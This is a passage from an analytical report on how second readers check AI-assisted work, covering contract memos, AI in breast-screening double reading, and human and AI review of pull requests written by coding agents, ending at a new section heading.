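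The colleague might resist the reasons better than the analyst did. They haven't spent half an hour with the system or endorsed its answer, and they can see that the explanation doesn't fit the wording of clause 14. But the analyst's approval makes the explanation more believable, as the first examiner's verdict did in the Mayfield case. If the analyst rewrites the explanation in their own words, the colleague may not realise that it came from an AI system. The sceptics who caught more errors in the emissions study by Beck and colleagues could use their scepticism only because they knew that an AI had extracted the figures.

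A direct test could give four groups of second readers the same contract and the same flawed memo. The first group would get no reasons, the second would get reasons labelled as the AI's, the third would get identical reasons under the analyst's name, and the fourth would get only page references. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much a colleague's endorsement adds.

Without such a test, it is safer to withhold the AI's explanation, like the analyst's verdict, until the colleague has written down an answer. The explanation is still useful after that. If the colleague has concluded that the company must stay for two years, the claim about a price review shows where the two readings differ, and the lawyer can settle the point by looking for a price review in the contract.

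## Clinical double reading and the settling of disagreements

If the company's lawyer settles the disagreement about clause 14 the wrong way, the company gains nothing from the colleague's work. Few offices track how such decisions turn out, but breast-screening programmes can, because later diagnoses show who was right. Most mammograms in Europe have two readers, and a third reader or a panel settles their disagreements.

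### Who sees what, and who decides

European guidelines recommend that the second reader should not know the first reader's verdict, and that an arbitrator or a consensus meeting should resolve disagreements. Countries apply this advice differently, as Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, shows with screening records from three of them:

| Country | Does the second reader see the first verdict? | What goes to arbitration or a meeting? | Cases on which the two readers disagreed |
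|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | No, at most centres | Every case that either reader flags | 2.3% |
| England | Yes, at most centres | Only disagreements, at most centres | 3.1% |
| Norway | No | Every case that either reader flags | 5.6% |

Gommers suggests that Norwegian readers may have disagreed most because they all worked blind, but Norway's scoring may matter more. Its readers rate suspicion from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counts as a flag, so a slight doubt is enough to create a disagreement. Most Swedish second readers also worked blind, yet Swedish pairs disagreed least. An organisation therefore can't judge how independent its readers are from how often they disagree.

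The Netherlands adds an intermediate step. When the two radiologists reading a mammogram disagree, one of them looks at it again and may call in a third. This takes little extra work, but the radiologist who looks again has already made a judgment and may be inclined to defend it.

In the studies that Gommers cites, double reading finds more cancers than single reading and leaves fewer to appear between screenings. Arbitration then reduces the number of women called back for tests they did not need.

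### Choosing who reads with whom

Programmes usually pair readers according to who is available. Gommers and colleagues tested whether pairing readers by their past performance would work better. They grouped the readers of 3.6 million mammograms by how many cancers they found and how many cases they flagged, then compared random pairing with six strategies for pairing similar or opposite readers. None of the six made a significant difference. Some pairs did much better than others, but a programme has to use all its readers, so every strategy that creates strong pairs also leaves weak ones.

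Real records contain only two readings of each mammogram, so the researchers built a statistical model that simulated every reader's verdict on every case. In the simulation, pairing readers with similar false-alarm rates helped a little. The share of healthy women flagged by at least one reader fell from 4.74% to 4.50% in Sweden, from 5.76% to 5.51% in England and from 8.30% to 8.03% in Norway. The share of cancers flagged did not change significantly.

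The reason is mostly arithmetic. If two readers wrongly flag shares *a* and *b* of healthy women, and do so independently, the chance that at least one flags a given woman is

*a* + *b* − *ab*

The total of *a* + *b* across the staff is the same however the programme pairs readers, but the total of *ab* is higher when similar readers work together. Take two readers who wrongly flag 2% of healthy women and two who wrongly flag 10%. On average, at least one reader in a pair wrongly flags 11.5% of healthy women if similar readers are paired, and 11.8% if they are mixed.

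These results don't contradict the earlier example in which a reader with different weaknesses caught more cancers. That example depended on which cases each reader found hard, while Gommers matched readers by their average rates. Gommers suggests that future work could pair readers who are good at spotting different kinds of abnormality.

### Four roles for the AI

AI can enter double reading in several places, and only some of them leave the human readers independent of it:

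| Role of the AI | What the human readers know | Are they independent of the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two readers | The human reader doesn't see its output, but arbitrators usually do | Yes, until arbitration |
| An aid | Every reader sees its marks | No |
| A sorter that decides how many people read each case | Possibly its score, or which pile the case came from | Only if the programme hides both |
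| An extra reader after the humans | Nothing until they have decided | Yes, until the extra review |

When both readers use the same aid, they may both miss the cancers it fails to mark, as Taib's readers often did. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found a similar pattern in 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With an AI aid, radiologists flagged fewer mammograms both with and without cancer, so their sensitivity fell from 84% to 78% while their specificity rose from 67% to 85%. A programme can withhold the aid until each reader has recorded a verdict, but the aid can still influence any later change to that verdict.

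Sorting cases by risk affects independence less obviously. A radiologist who knows that a case comes from the low-risk pile already knows the AI's opinion. If the programme assigns only one reader to that pile, nobody else will look at the case.

### Seventy more cancers flagged, nine more recalled

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) asked arbitrators to settle thousands of real cases to find out how they judged an AI reader's flags. The researchers took the mammograms of 50,000 women from two London screening centres and analysed those of 45,602. Most of the excluded cases were ones the AI could not process, such as women with implants. (A different Warren led the fact-checking experiment described earlier.)

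In the human arm, both verdicts came from the mammogram's original readers. In the AI arm, Google's AI system replaced the second reader. Whenever a centre's rules called for arbitration, two of 22 accredited readers made a fresh decision together, 8,732 times in all. They looked at the mammograms, including any from the previous screening, before they saw the two verdicts. They knew when one verdict was the AI's, and only one of the 22 had used AI before.

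The researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. This period includes the next screening, three years later, so many of the 723 cancers were probably invisible or barely visible on the original mammogram. That is why the final sensitivity looks low, at 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm. Without the cancers found at the next screening, sensitivity would be about 69% and 68%.

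The published percentages translate into these numbers of cancers:

| When the cancer came to light | Two humans: flagged by either | Two humans: recalled after arbitration | Human and AI: flagged by either | Human and AI: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Before the next screening (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screening (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
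| All (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

The first row favors the two humans, because a cancer could be found at this screening only if one of them had flagged it. Even so, the pair that included the AI flagged 70 more cancers overall. After arbitration it was ahead by nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the cancers found later, the panels recalled 41% of those flagged in the human arm and only 25% of those flagged in the AI arm.

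Arbitration cut the AI arm's sensitivity from 65.4% to 49.2%, but it also raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, which would spare roughly 3,900 healthy women a recall. The count of lost cancers is slightly pessimistic, because the study counts a cancer as detected if the woman is recalled, and some of these cancers might have been too small for further tests to find at the time.

Using the AI halved the number of ordinary readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every flag. Counting an arbitration as five readings, Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, but multiplying out their published counts gives a fall of about a third at both. Different staff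 may do the ordinary readings and the arbitrations, so the people who gain time may not be those who arbitrate.

### Why the panels overruled the AI

The panels overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these cases. Of those 84, the AI had marked only the cancer in 24, the cancer and something harmless in 20, and one cancer but not another in four. In the remaining 36, it had not marked the cancer correctly.

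It is hard to blame the panels for those 36, because they looked where the AI pointed and the cancer was somewhere else. A colleague who correctly says that the company can't leave for two years, but cites clause 9 instead of clause 14, could easily be overruled in the same way. The lawyer would read clause 9, find nothing about termination, and approve the memo.

In the other 48 cases, the panel dismissed at least one accurate mark. One likely reason is that the panels, unlike the AI, could often compare the mammogram with an earlier one. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. Radiologists usually worry less about a feature that hasn't changed, though in these women the reassurance was false.

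The AI's display gave the panels little help. It drew boxes around suspicious areas but showed no scores, so strong and marginal suspicions looked the same. False marks may also have distracted the panels. The 93 women had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer.

In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026), two members of Google's team, respond to the 93 cases by calling for research on building experts' trust and explaining the AI's results better. More trust alone would lead panels to recall more healthy women. The panels also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, so accepting all its flags would have meant recalling about 25 more healthy women for each of the 93 cancers. Panels need a way to tell correct flags from false alarms. A confidence score for each mark, or an AI that also compares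 earlier mammograms, might provide that. A more persuasive explanation could make panels accept more flags of both kinds.

### Panels for cases that only the AI flagged

A programme can keep its normal double reading and use the AI afterwards. The GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), did this with 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. The two readers, and the third who settled their disagreements, could not see the AI's output. If they decided not to recall a woman whom the AI had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed the case with the AI's marks visible.

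The panel reviewed 1,345 such cases and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review increased the number found by 10.4%. Four of the 11 cases had already been through arbitration, where a third reader had overruled an original reader who was suspicious. The panel reopened those decisions only because the AI had flagged the cases.

The panel's instructions to recall women for subtle changes that might point to cancer, as well as for visibly suspicious findings, may have helped. The panel completed 63% of its reviews in no more than 30 seconds, and it dismissed more than half of the flags because nothing seemed to have changed since an earlier mammogram. De Vries and colleagues take this as evidence that senior readers can assess the AI critically and override it quickly. They may be right, but the London panels also relied on earlier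 mammograms when they dismissed real cancers. The Scottish women don't yet have three years of follow-up, so nobody knows how many of the 1,290 whom the panel cleared had cancer.

The extra review increased the number of readings by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. The researchers then simulated also having the AI replace the second reader whenever it and the first reader agreed that a woman need not come back. Together, the two changes would still find the 11 extra cancers and leave the recall rate about the same. They would save 31% of readings if one person did each extra review, but the live panel had two or three people, which would reduce the saving to 25% or 19%.

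A German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gain but greater drawbacks. It added an AI reader to the usual two for 15,356 women. The radiologists first read without the AI, then saw its results at the consensus meeting. Of the 115 cancers found, ten were flagged only by the AI. But with the AI, the radiologists discussed 2,264 cases at the meeting instead of 1,403 and recalled 838 women instead of 689, or about 15 extra women for each extra cancer.

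The German results also give some idea of how often the AI misses the same cancers as radiologists. The average radiologist missed 23.5% of the 115 cancers. If two radiologists' misses were independent, both would miss 5.5%, but the actual pairs missed 8.7%. For one radiologist and the AI, the figure would be 2.7% if their misses were independent, and the researchers estimated 3.5%. The AI was therefore probably a better partner for a radiologist than a second radiologist was, although the difference is only a few cancers and the study could not count any that all three readers missed.

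The AI's advantage looks smaller after accounting for cancer type. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a relatively low-risk type. Its 13 misses included four of the 12 triple-negative cancers, which are aggressive. Replacing a radiologist with the AI might catch more cancers but miss more of the dangerous ones.

Consensus meetings may also hold AI flags to a stricter standard than those of colleagues. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms, and a meeting considered their flags. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the first two columns of results below, and multiplying them gives the third:

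| Who flagged the case | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| The AI alone | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The meetings recalled women flagged only by one radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, yet the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. The meetings also seem to have trusted agreement between two radiologists too much. When both radiologists flagged a case and the AI did not, the meetings recalled more women than when the AI agreed with one radiologist, but about a seventh as many cancers were found per flag. These figures leave out cancers among women who were not recalled, so they can't show exactly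 how many of the AI's flags the meetings should have accepted.

### Sorting cases in the MASAI trial

MASAI, the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening, tested a very different workflow. The Swedish trial randomised 105,934 women and used AI to score each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. The AI also helped the radiologists detect abnormalities. The control group had standard double reading without AI.

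The final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers diagnosed after screening had missed them, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first difference was not statistically significant, but it was enough to show that the AI workflow's rate was not more than 20% higher, the trial's threshold for worse. The rise in sensitivity was significant. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* adds that the workflow cut the reading workload by 44%. MASAI's sensitivity is much higher than the London study's, partly because its calculation leaves out cancers found at the next screening.

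This is strong evidence against insisting on two human readers for every case. Most women in the AI group had one reader, who was not independent of the AI, and the group did at least as well as women with two unaided readers. The invented example earlier supported the opposite conclusion, partly because it assumed that unaided readers would easily find most of the cancers the AI failed to mark. In MASAI, a second radiologist would probably have found few extra cancers among the low-scoring mammograms, and two radiologists still read the high-scoring ones.

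The trial's results don't show how much of the improvement came from the sorting and how much from the marks. Researchers in Victoria, Australia, separated the two in simulations based on 149,105 past screening visits. When the AI only sorted cases, sending 90% of them to a single reader, sensitivity fell from 79.8% to 77.2%. Sorting matched standard double reading only if radiologists also used the AI's output to correct about 15% of the errors they made on cases the AI got right. The Australian team used a different AI system, but their result suggests that the marks accounted for much of the improvement in MASAI.

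The same researchers simulated an AI that replaced one of the two readers. Sensitivity rose to 82.3% and specificity from 96.0% to 96.3%, a better result than in London. The simulated arbitrator may explain the difference. It upheld 97.5% of the cancers referred to it, a rate taken from past records of human arbitrators. Those records overstate arbitrators' accuracy, because a cancer they dismissed counted as a miss only if it appeared before the next screening. The simulation also assumed that arbitrators would treat an AI's flag like a colleague's, but the London panels recalled a much smaller share of the later cancers in the AI arm.

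The Australian team tested what would happen if arbitrators trusted the AI too much. Arbitrators would have to defer to the AI in about 30% of disagreements before sensitivity fell below that of standard double reading. The London results point to the opposite risk, that arbitrators will reject too many of the AI's correct flags.

### When the first reader agrees with the AI

Most of these studies test whether an AI system can replace a human reader or add to the work of two. A second reader of the contract memo has the reverse task of catching an error that AI has reinforced. In London, Scotland and Germany, the human readers formed their first verdicts without seeing the AI's, so the AI could not have caused mistakes in those verdicts. MASAI's radiologists used the AI, but most women's mammograms had no second human reader to catch what the first missed. A direct test would need a first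 reader with AI, a second reader without it, and an arbitrator to settle their disagreements.

In such a test, the arbitrator would often face two opinions against one, as when the AI marks nothing, the first reader agrees that the mammogram is clear, and the blind second reader flags a cancer. The closest real cases are those in ScreenTrustCAD that only one radiologist flagged, and the meetings dismissed 86% of them. The dismissals may usually have been right, since the other radiologist and the AI had read separately and neither had found anything suspicious.

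A first reader who has seen the AI's output provides weaker evidence. Taib's readers missed 29% of the cancers the AI had not marked when they read without its output, and 61% when they read with it. Suppose that both kinds of reader correctly pass 95% of healthy mammograms. A "clear" verdict should then cut the odds of cancer by about 70% if the reader was unaided (0.29 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.31), but by only about 36% if the reader was aided (0.61 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.64).

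An arbitrator who weighs both verdicts equally will dismiss too many of the second reader's correct objections. The company's lawyer could easily make this mistake if the memo omits the analyst's use of an AI system.

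## Code review when AI wrote the change

The lawyer in the contract case may never learn that the analyst used AI, but software projects usually keep better records. A programmer who wants to change a shared program opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that the project holds until someone accepts it. Colleagues can read the changed lines, comment on them, ask for corrections or approve them. Someone then merges the change, making it part of the shared program. The record shows who proposed the change, who commented on it and who approved it.

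AI coding agents now open pull requests themselves. A developer describes a task, and the agent edits the files, runs the tests and submits the result for review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 400,000 pull requests that OpenAI's agent Codex opened on the code-hosting site GitHub in the two months after Codex was released.

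### Author or tool?

When an agent writes a change, it is unclear who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the developer who gave it the task is a second reader whose approval is an independent check. If the agent is a tool, the developer is the author and is reviewing their own work.

Suppose the company in the contract case wants a program that shows the earliest date it can leave each contract. A developer tells an agent to add 90 days to the date of notice, forgetting that some contracts have a minimum term. The agent writes code that follows the instruction, along with tests that confirm it. The agent also makes its own mistake by counting 90 working days instead of 90 calendar days in one place.

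The developer may well notice the working days, because they asked for something else, but they probably won't notice the missing minimum term, because the code does what they had in mind. A colleague who knows the contracts could spot it if they ask what the program should do, rather than only comparing the code with its description.

As a second reader, the developer is therefore reasonably good at catching the agent's slips but poor at catching mistakes in the instructions. The developer also becomes less independent while working with the agent. After an hour of discussing the design, they may have accepted the agent's reasons for a bad decision, much as the analyst accepted the explanation of clause 14.

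### Opposite conclusions from the same reviews

Agarwal and colleagues show how much depends on the choice of author. They collected the pull requests of 2,860 public GitHub projects up to February 2026 and recorded which humans had taken part in each review. The table gives the average project's shares of merged changes:

| Humans who took part in the review | Agents' changes | People's changes |
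|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent is considered a tool, an independent review needs someone other than the developer who invoked it. Under this definition, 25.4% of agents' changes had an independent review, about half the 48.0% rate for people's changes in the same projects. If the agent is considered the author, the developer who invoked it also counts as an independent reviewer, and the rate for agents' changes rises to 65.5%, about a third higher than the rate for people's changes.

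Treating the agent as a tool is safer for catching AI-reinforced errors, because the developer who invoked it is the person most likely to believe its mistakes. The 40.1% still had some human check, and some of those developers may have read every line. A colleague may also have looked at a change without leaving a comment. The comparison is also blurred because the researchers recognised agents mainly by account names, branch names and similar traces, so an agent's code counted as a person's change if a developer submitted it under their own name without such traces.

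Projects have become much less likely to merge agents' changes without human review. Unreviewed changes fell from more than half of merged agent changes in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for people's changes, which held steady at about 14%. (The table shows a higher figure because it includes the early months and weights small and large projects equally.) Much of the drop came from review by at least one person, who may be the developer who invoked the agent. Reviews by a second person grew only modestly.

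This trend can coexist with the growing leniency that Yu and colleagues found among people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes, since more changes may get a reader while each reader objects less often. The median time to merge an agent's change also rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. That could mean that reviewers read more closely or that changes waited longer for review.

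In projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Tests may look harmless because customers never run them. But reviewers often approve a change because it passes its tests, and the tests for the contract program would pass despite the missing minimum term.

### Reviews by other agents

A pull request can also attract many comments without much human judgement, because agents review code as well as write it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 20,621 had no recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 7,625, humans alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed the remaining 4,034. Humans therefore left a recorded review on only 16% of the pull requests.

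The gap between agents' and people's changes almost disappears within the same projects. For projects where the researchers had both kinds of change, their counts give these shares:

| Who reviewed the change | 9,616 agents' changes | 5,574 people's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on record | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Agents only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Humans and agents | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Humans only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

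Humans visibly reviewed about 30% of all the changes in each column. The overall figure for agents' changes is lower because of the remaining projects, where humans visibly reviewed only about 10%. Many projects evidently review few changes of any kind, so a low rate of human review for agents' changes may reflect the project more than the agent.

The content of human comments differed more between agents' and people's changes than the rate of participation did. In the projects with both kinds of change, 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on people's changes. A reviewer who gives such instructions is helping to produce the next version, so after several rounds they are partly checking their own work, even if they judged the code carefully before each instruction.

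These counts don't measure how closely anyone read the code. Duma and colleagues count a bare "looks good to me" as human review, and an approval with no comment as no review. They also include changes that nobody merged, which is one reason their figures differ from those of Agarwal and colleagues.

### A company that doubled its output

Companies that require reviews need enough people to do them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told the developers to use AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026 output per active developer had roughly doubled, and about 90% of changes carried the company's label for AI-written work.

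The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying the human review rates to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 earlier changes:

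| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that no human reviewed grew ninefold, even though the reviewers commented on about two thirds more changes than before.

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. If reviewers had read as closely as before and the code had been just as good, the number they commented on should have doubled too. Either a smaller share of changes needed a comment, perhaps because an AI reviewer had already raised the obvious points, or people were reading less closely.

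The usual signs of trouble did not get worse. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature.

These results count against a sudden flood of obvious failures. If human reviewers had been stopping many serious errors, and nothing had replaced them, the company would probably have had to undo more changes. But a flat revert rate says little about how many errors escape. Let *e* be the share of changes that contain an error, *m* the share of those errors that pass review, and *u* the chance that someone later notices an escaped error and undoes the change. The share of changes that the company undoes because of errors is then

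*e* × *m* × *u*

Suppose that 10% of changes contain an error, reviewers miss half of these, and the company later undoes 40% of the faulty changes they missed. It undoes 2% of all changes and leaves errors in 3%. Now suppose that reviewers grow careless and miss 80% of the faulty changes. With fewer people reading the code, the company also notices and undoes only 25% of the ones they missed. It still undoes 2% of all changes, but now leaves errors in 6%.

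A flat rate could also have more encouraging explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught as many errors as the people they replaced, or the agents may have made fewer errors. Human reviewers may also have caught few of these errors before, so the company lost little when they read less. He et al. can't separate these explanations because the company changed how it wrote and reviewed code over the same months.

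A two-week count of bug fixes can also miss defects that take longer to cause harm. The missing minimum term in the contract program, for example, might not matter until the company tries to leave a contract a year later. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold by April 2026, faster than the 1.8-fold growth in all changes in the same analysis. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old defects or repairing new AI-written code, but the researchers had no records of reported defects to show which.

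Some faults never lead to a revert. In *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), Huang and colleagues found that agents often wrote code that duplicated what a project already had. They also found that reviewers responded more neutrally or positively to agents' changes than to people's. Duplicated code can work well, but someone who later fixes a mistake in one copy may not know about the others.

### Starting from an AI-written review

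By April 2026, most changes at the company that He and colleagues studied had an AI review. A human reviewer who reads the AI's comments before the code is doing a primed check. A 2024 experiment shows a possible effect of this, although it used GPT-4, which is much weaker than current models.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, analysed 72 reviews in which 29 developers checked short programs containing planted faults. The developers did a third of the reviews without help, a third starting from a GPT-4 review they could edit, and a third starting from a review that named every planted fault. The researchers had written this last type of review themselves but presented it as AI-written.

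| Starting point | Problems reported per review, on average | Planted faults found in a typical review | Different lines commented on, across all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 7.7 | 50% | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 11.8 | 50% | 371 |
| A complete review | 9.6 | 100% | 407 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of its points and looked mainly at the lines it mentioned. They reported more problems than developers working without help, but the extra problems were minor, and they found no more of the faults planted in the code. Two outside developers had rated the planted faults as the most serious, though most of these made the code harder to maintain rather than causing it to fail.

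The AI's review should have helped more than this. GPT-4 identified 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers without help typically found half. If developers had searched as usual and then added GPT-4's findings, and if their misses had been independent of the AI's, they would have found 71% of the faults (1 − 0.50 × 0.58). Faults that are hard for both would lower that figure, and the calculation mixes an average with a median. Still, developers who had the AI's review did no better than those who worked alone, so they probably relied on its comments in place of some of their own searching.

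The complete review, by contrast, raised the catch rate, because developers accepted nearly all of its correct points. Better AI reviewers should therefore raise the catch rate of people who start from their reviews. Agarwal and colleagues quote a source reporting that one commercial product found about 82% of planted bugs. But a human reader who looks mainly where the AI points will find few of the faults that the AI misses.

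Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the human reviewer has submitted comments. The reviewer then looks for problems independently of the AI, and the team still gets the AI's findings. Waiting to show the review would have added little time in their experiment, because neither kind of ready-made review made the developers significantly faster. They had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

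### Checking the change against the task

A code reviewer can't be completely blind, because they have to read the change to check it. But they can work out what the change should do before reading the agent's description, its tests or any AI review. A colleague reviewing the contract program could take three contracts from the files and write down the correct leaving dates before opening the code. If one has a minimum term, the program's date for it will be wrong, and the colleague will know why.

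Some reviewers say they do something similar. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they review changes by people and changes generated mainly by AI:

| What respondents reported | Person's change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
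| Usually approve once they can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Rewrite some or all of the difficult logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Block the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

When AI wrote the change, respondents review it in ways that would suit a second reader. They rely less on tests, which the same agent may have written, and more on their own reasoning. They also give higher priority to running the code and lower priority to working out the change's purpose from its description, which makes them less dependent on an AI-written justification.

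People don't always review the way they say they do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. The researchers varied whether a label attributed the revision to a person or to AI, and found that the label had no clear effect on the developers' decisions. More complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions. In a study by Tang and others, 28 participants checked and repaired code from a language model. Those who knew that a model had written the code put more effort into some checks and did better on some measures.

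The task may explain the difference, since repairing code requires a closer reading than accepting or rejecting a revision. The survey respondents may also have been thinking of more than a label, since the AI-written changes they see may be larger or come from people who can't explain them. Records from the company that He and colleagues studied offer some support for the survey. After allowing for the author, the month and the size of the change, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. But those figures are averages, and they accompanied the large rise in changes that no human reviewed.

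Respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve most often mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as business rules or earlier technical decisions. The minimum term is an example of such knowledge. One respondent complained that duplication is "harder to review from within the small context of just files changed", which is the same difficulty a colleague has when given only clause 14.

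A reviewer can often fill such gaps by asking a human author why they made a choice. When an agent wrote the change, the developer may not know why. If the developer asks the agent and passes on its reply, the reviewer gets another AI-written justification, which now appears to have a colleague's support. In the survey, 71% of respondents said they would ask a human author to clarify difficult logic, but only 50% would ask the person who had prompted an AI.

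*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same survey to examine when reviewers think an AI-written change is worth their time. Respondents wanted a limited change with a clear reason behind it, testing beyond the project's automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. If the developer leaves that work undone, the reviewer has to do it. This takes time and can also make the review less independent, since a reviewer who has to reconstruct the purpose from the code may adopt the agent's interpretation.

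### Who may approve

Projects can settle some of these questions with rules. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes, which found that 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects had a policy on AI contributions. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted work, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Requiring human involvement does not guarantee a second reader, because the human may be the developer who invoked the agent.

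GitHub has a stricter rule for its own agent, Copilot. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a developer who asks Copilot for a change can't supply one of the approvals that a project requires. The rule treats the developer like an author, so in a project that requires one approval, a colleague has to approve the change. If the developer's own approval counted, only one person would be responsible for the change instead of two. The rule has no effect in projects that require no approvals, and it doesn't stop the colleague from reading Copilot's explanation before reviewing the code.

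Since September 2026, GitHub has offered an option to count Copilot's approval of a change towards the required approvals, so an approval no longer has to come from a person. The option, announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, is still in public preview and is off by default. Without it, Copilot only leaves a comment, which does not count as an approval. Administrators can restrict the option to certain files, and Copilot's approval lapses if someone adds to the change afterwards.

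GitHub (2026) had announced in August that Copilot could automatically review changes by bots, including its own coding agent. The two announcements leave open whether Copilot's approval of its own change would count. If it did, a project that required one approval could merge the contract program without any human reading it, except perhaps the developer who forgot the minimum term.

A fresh AI review could still catch the agent's mistake with working days, because the reviewer wouldn't have seen the conversation that produced the code. It would be less likely to notice the missing minimum term if it received the same incomplete instructions. As with the memo, a person or system would have to check the program against the contracts themselves.

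Teams can also decide which parts of a program need a human reader. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a check that reads a policy file in the project. The file can set how many people must approve a change to each part of the code, and where Anthropic's AI, Claude, may approve changes. If several rules cover a change, the strictest one applies. A team could require two people to approve changes to payment code and let Claude approve corrections to the documentation.

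Some practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues analysed favour this approach because requiring human approval for everything slows routine work. Its weakness is similar to that of sorting mammograms by risk, in that a change placed in the low-risk group may get no human reader. A file's location is also only a rough guide to risk. The contract program's error is in a line of ordinary date arithmetic, which a team might easily leave to the AI.

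Teams could also require a more experienced reader. In March 2026 journalists reported that Amazon had begun to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes, but the company denied it. Such a rule could bring in someone who did not invoke the agent and who knows the unwritten requirements. It would also add work for a small group of people who are already busy. A practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues complains that "seniors are rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs".

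## Editors, peer reviewers and other checkers of AI-assisted text

A reviewer who doubts the contract program can run it and see which date it gives, but can't check a memo, an article or a book that way. Editors and scientific peer reviewers mostly judge the argument, the style and whether the claims sound plausible to someone who knows the subject. They usually trust that the quotations are genuine and that the sources and data exist.

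Suppose the analyst's memo also quotes an email in which the supplier accepts a 90-day exit. The colleague might ask whether the email binds the supplier, but is unlikely to ask whether the supplier sent it. That trust used to be reasonable, because authors rarely invented quotations by accident. An honest author who works with an AI system can now do so, and quotations are the part of the text that the next reader is least likely to check.

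### Quotations that survived five rounds of editing

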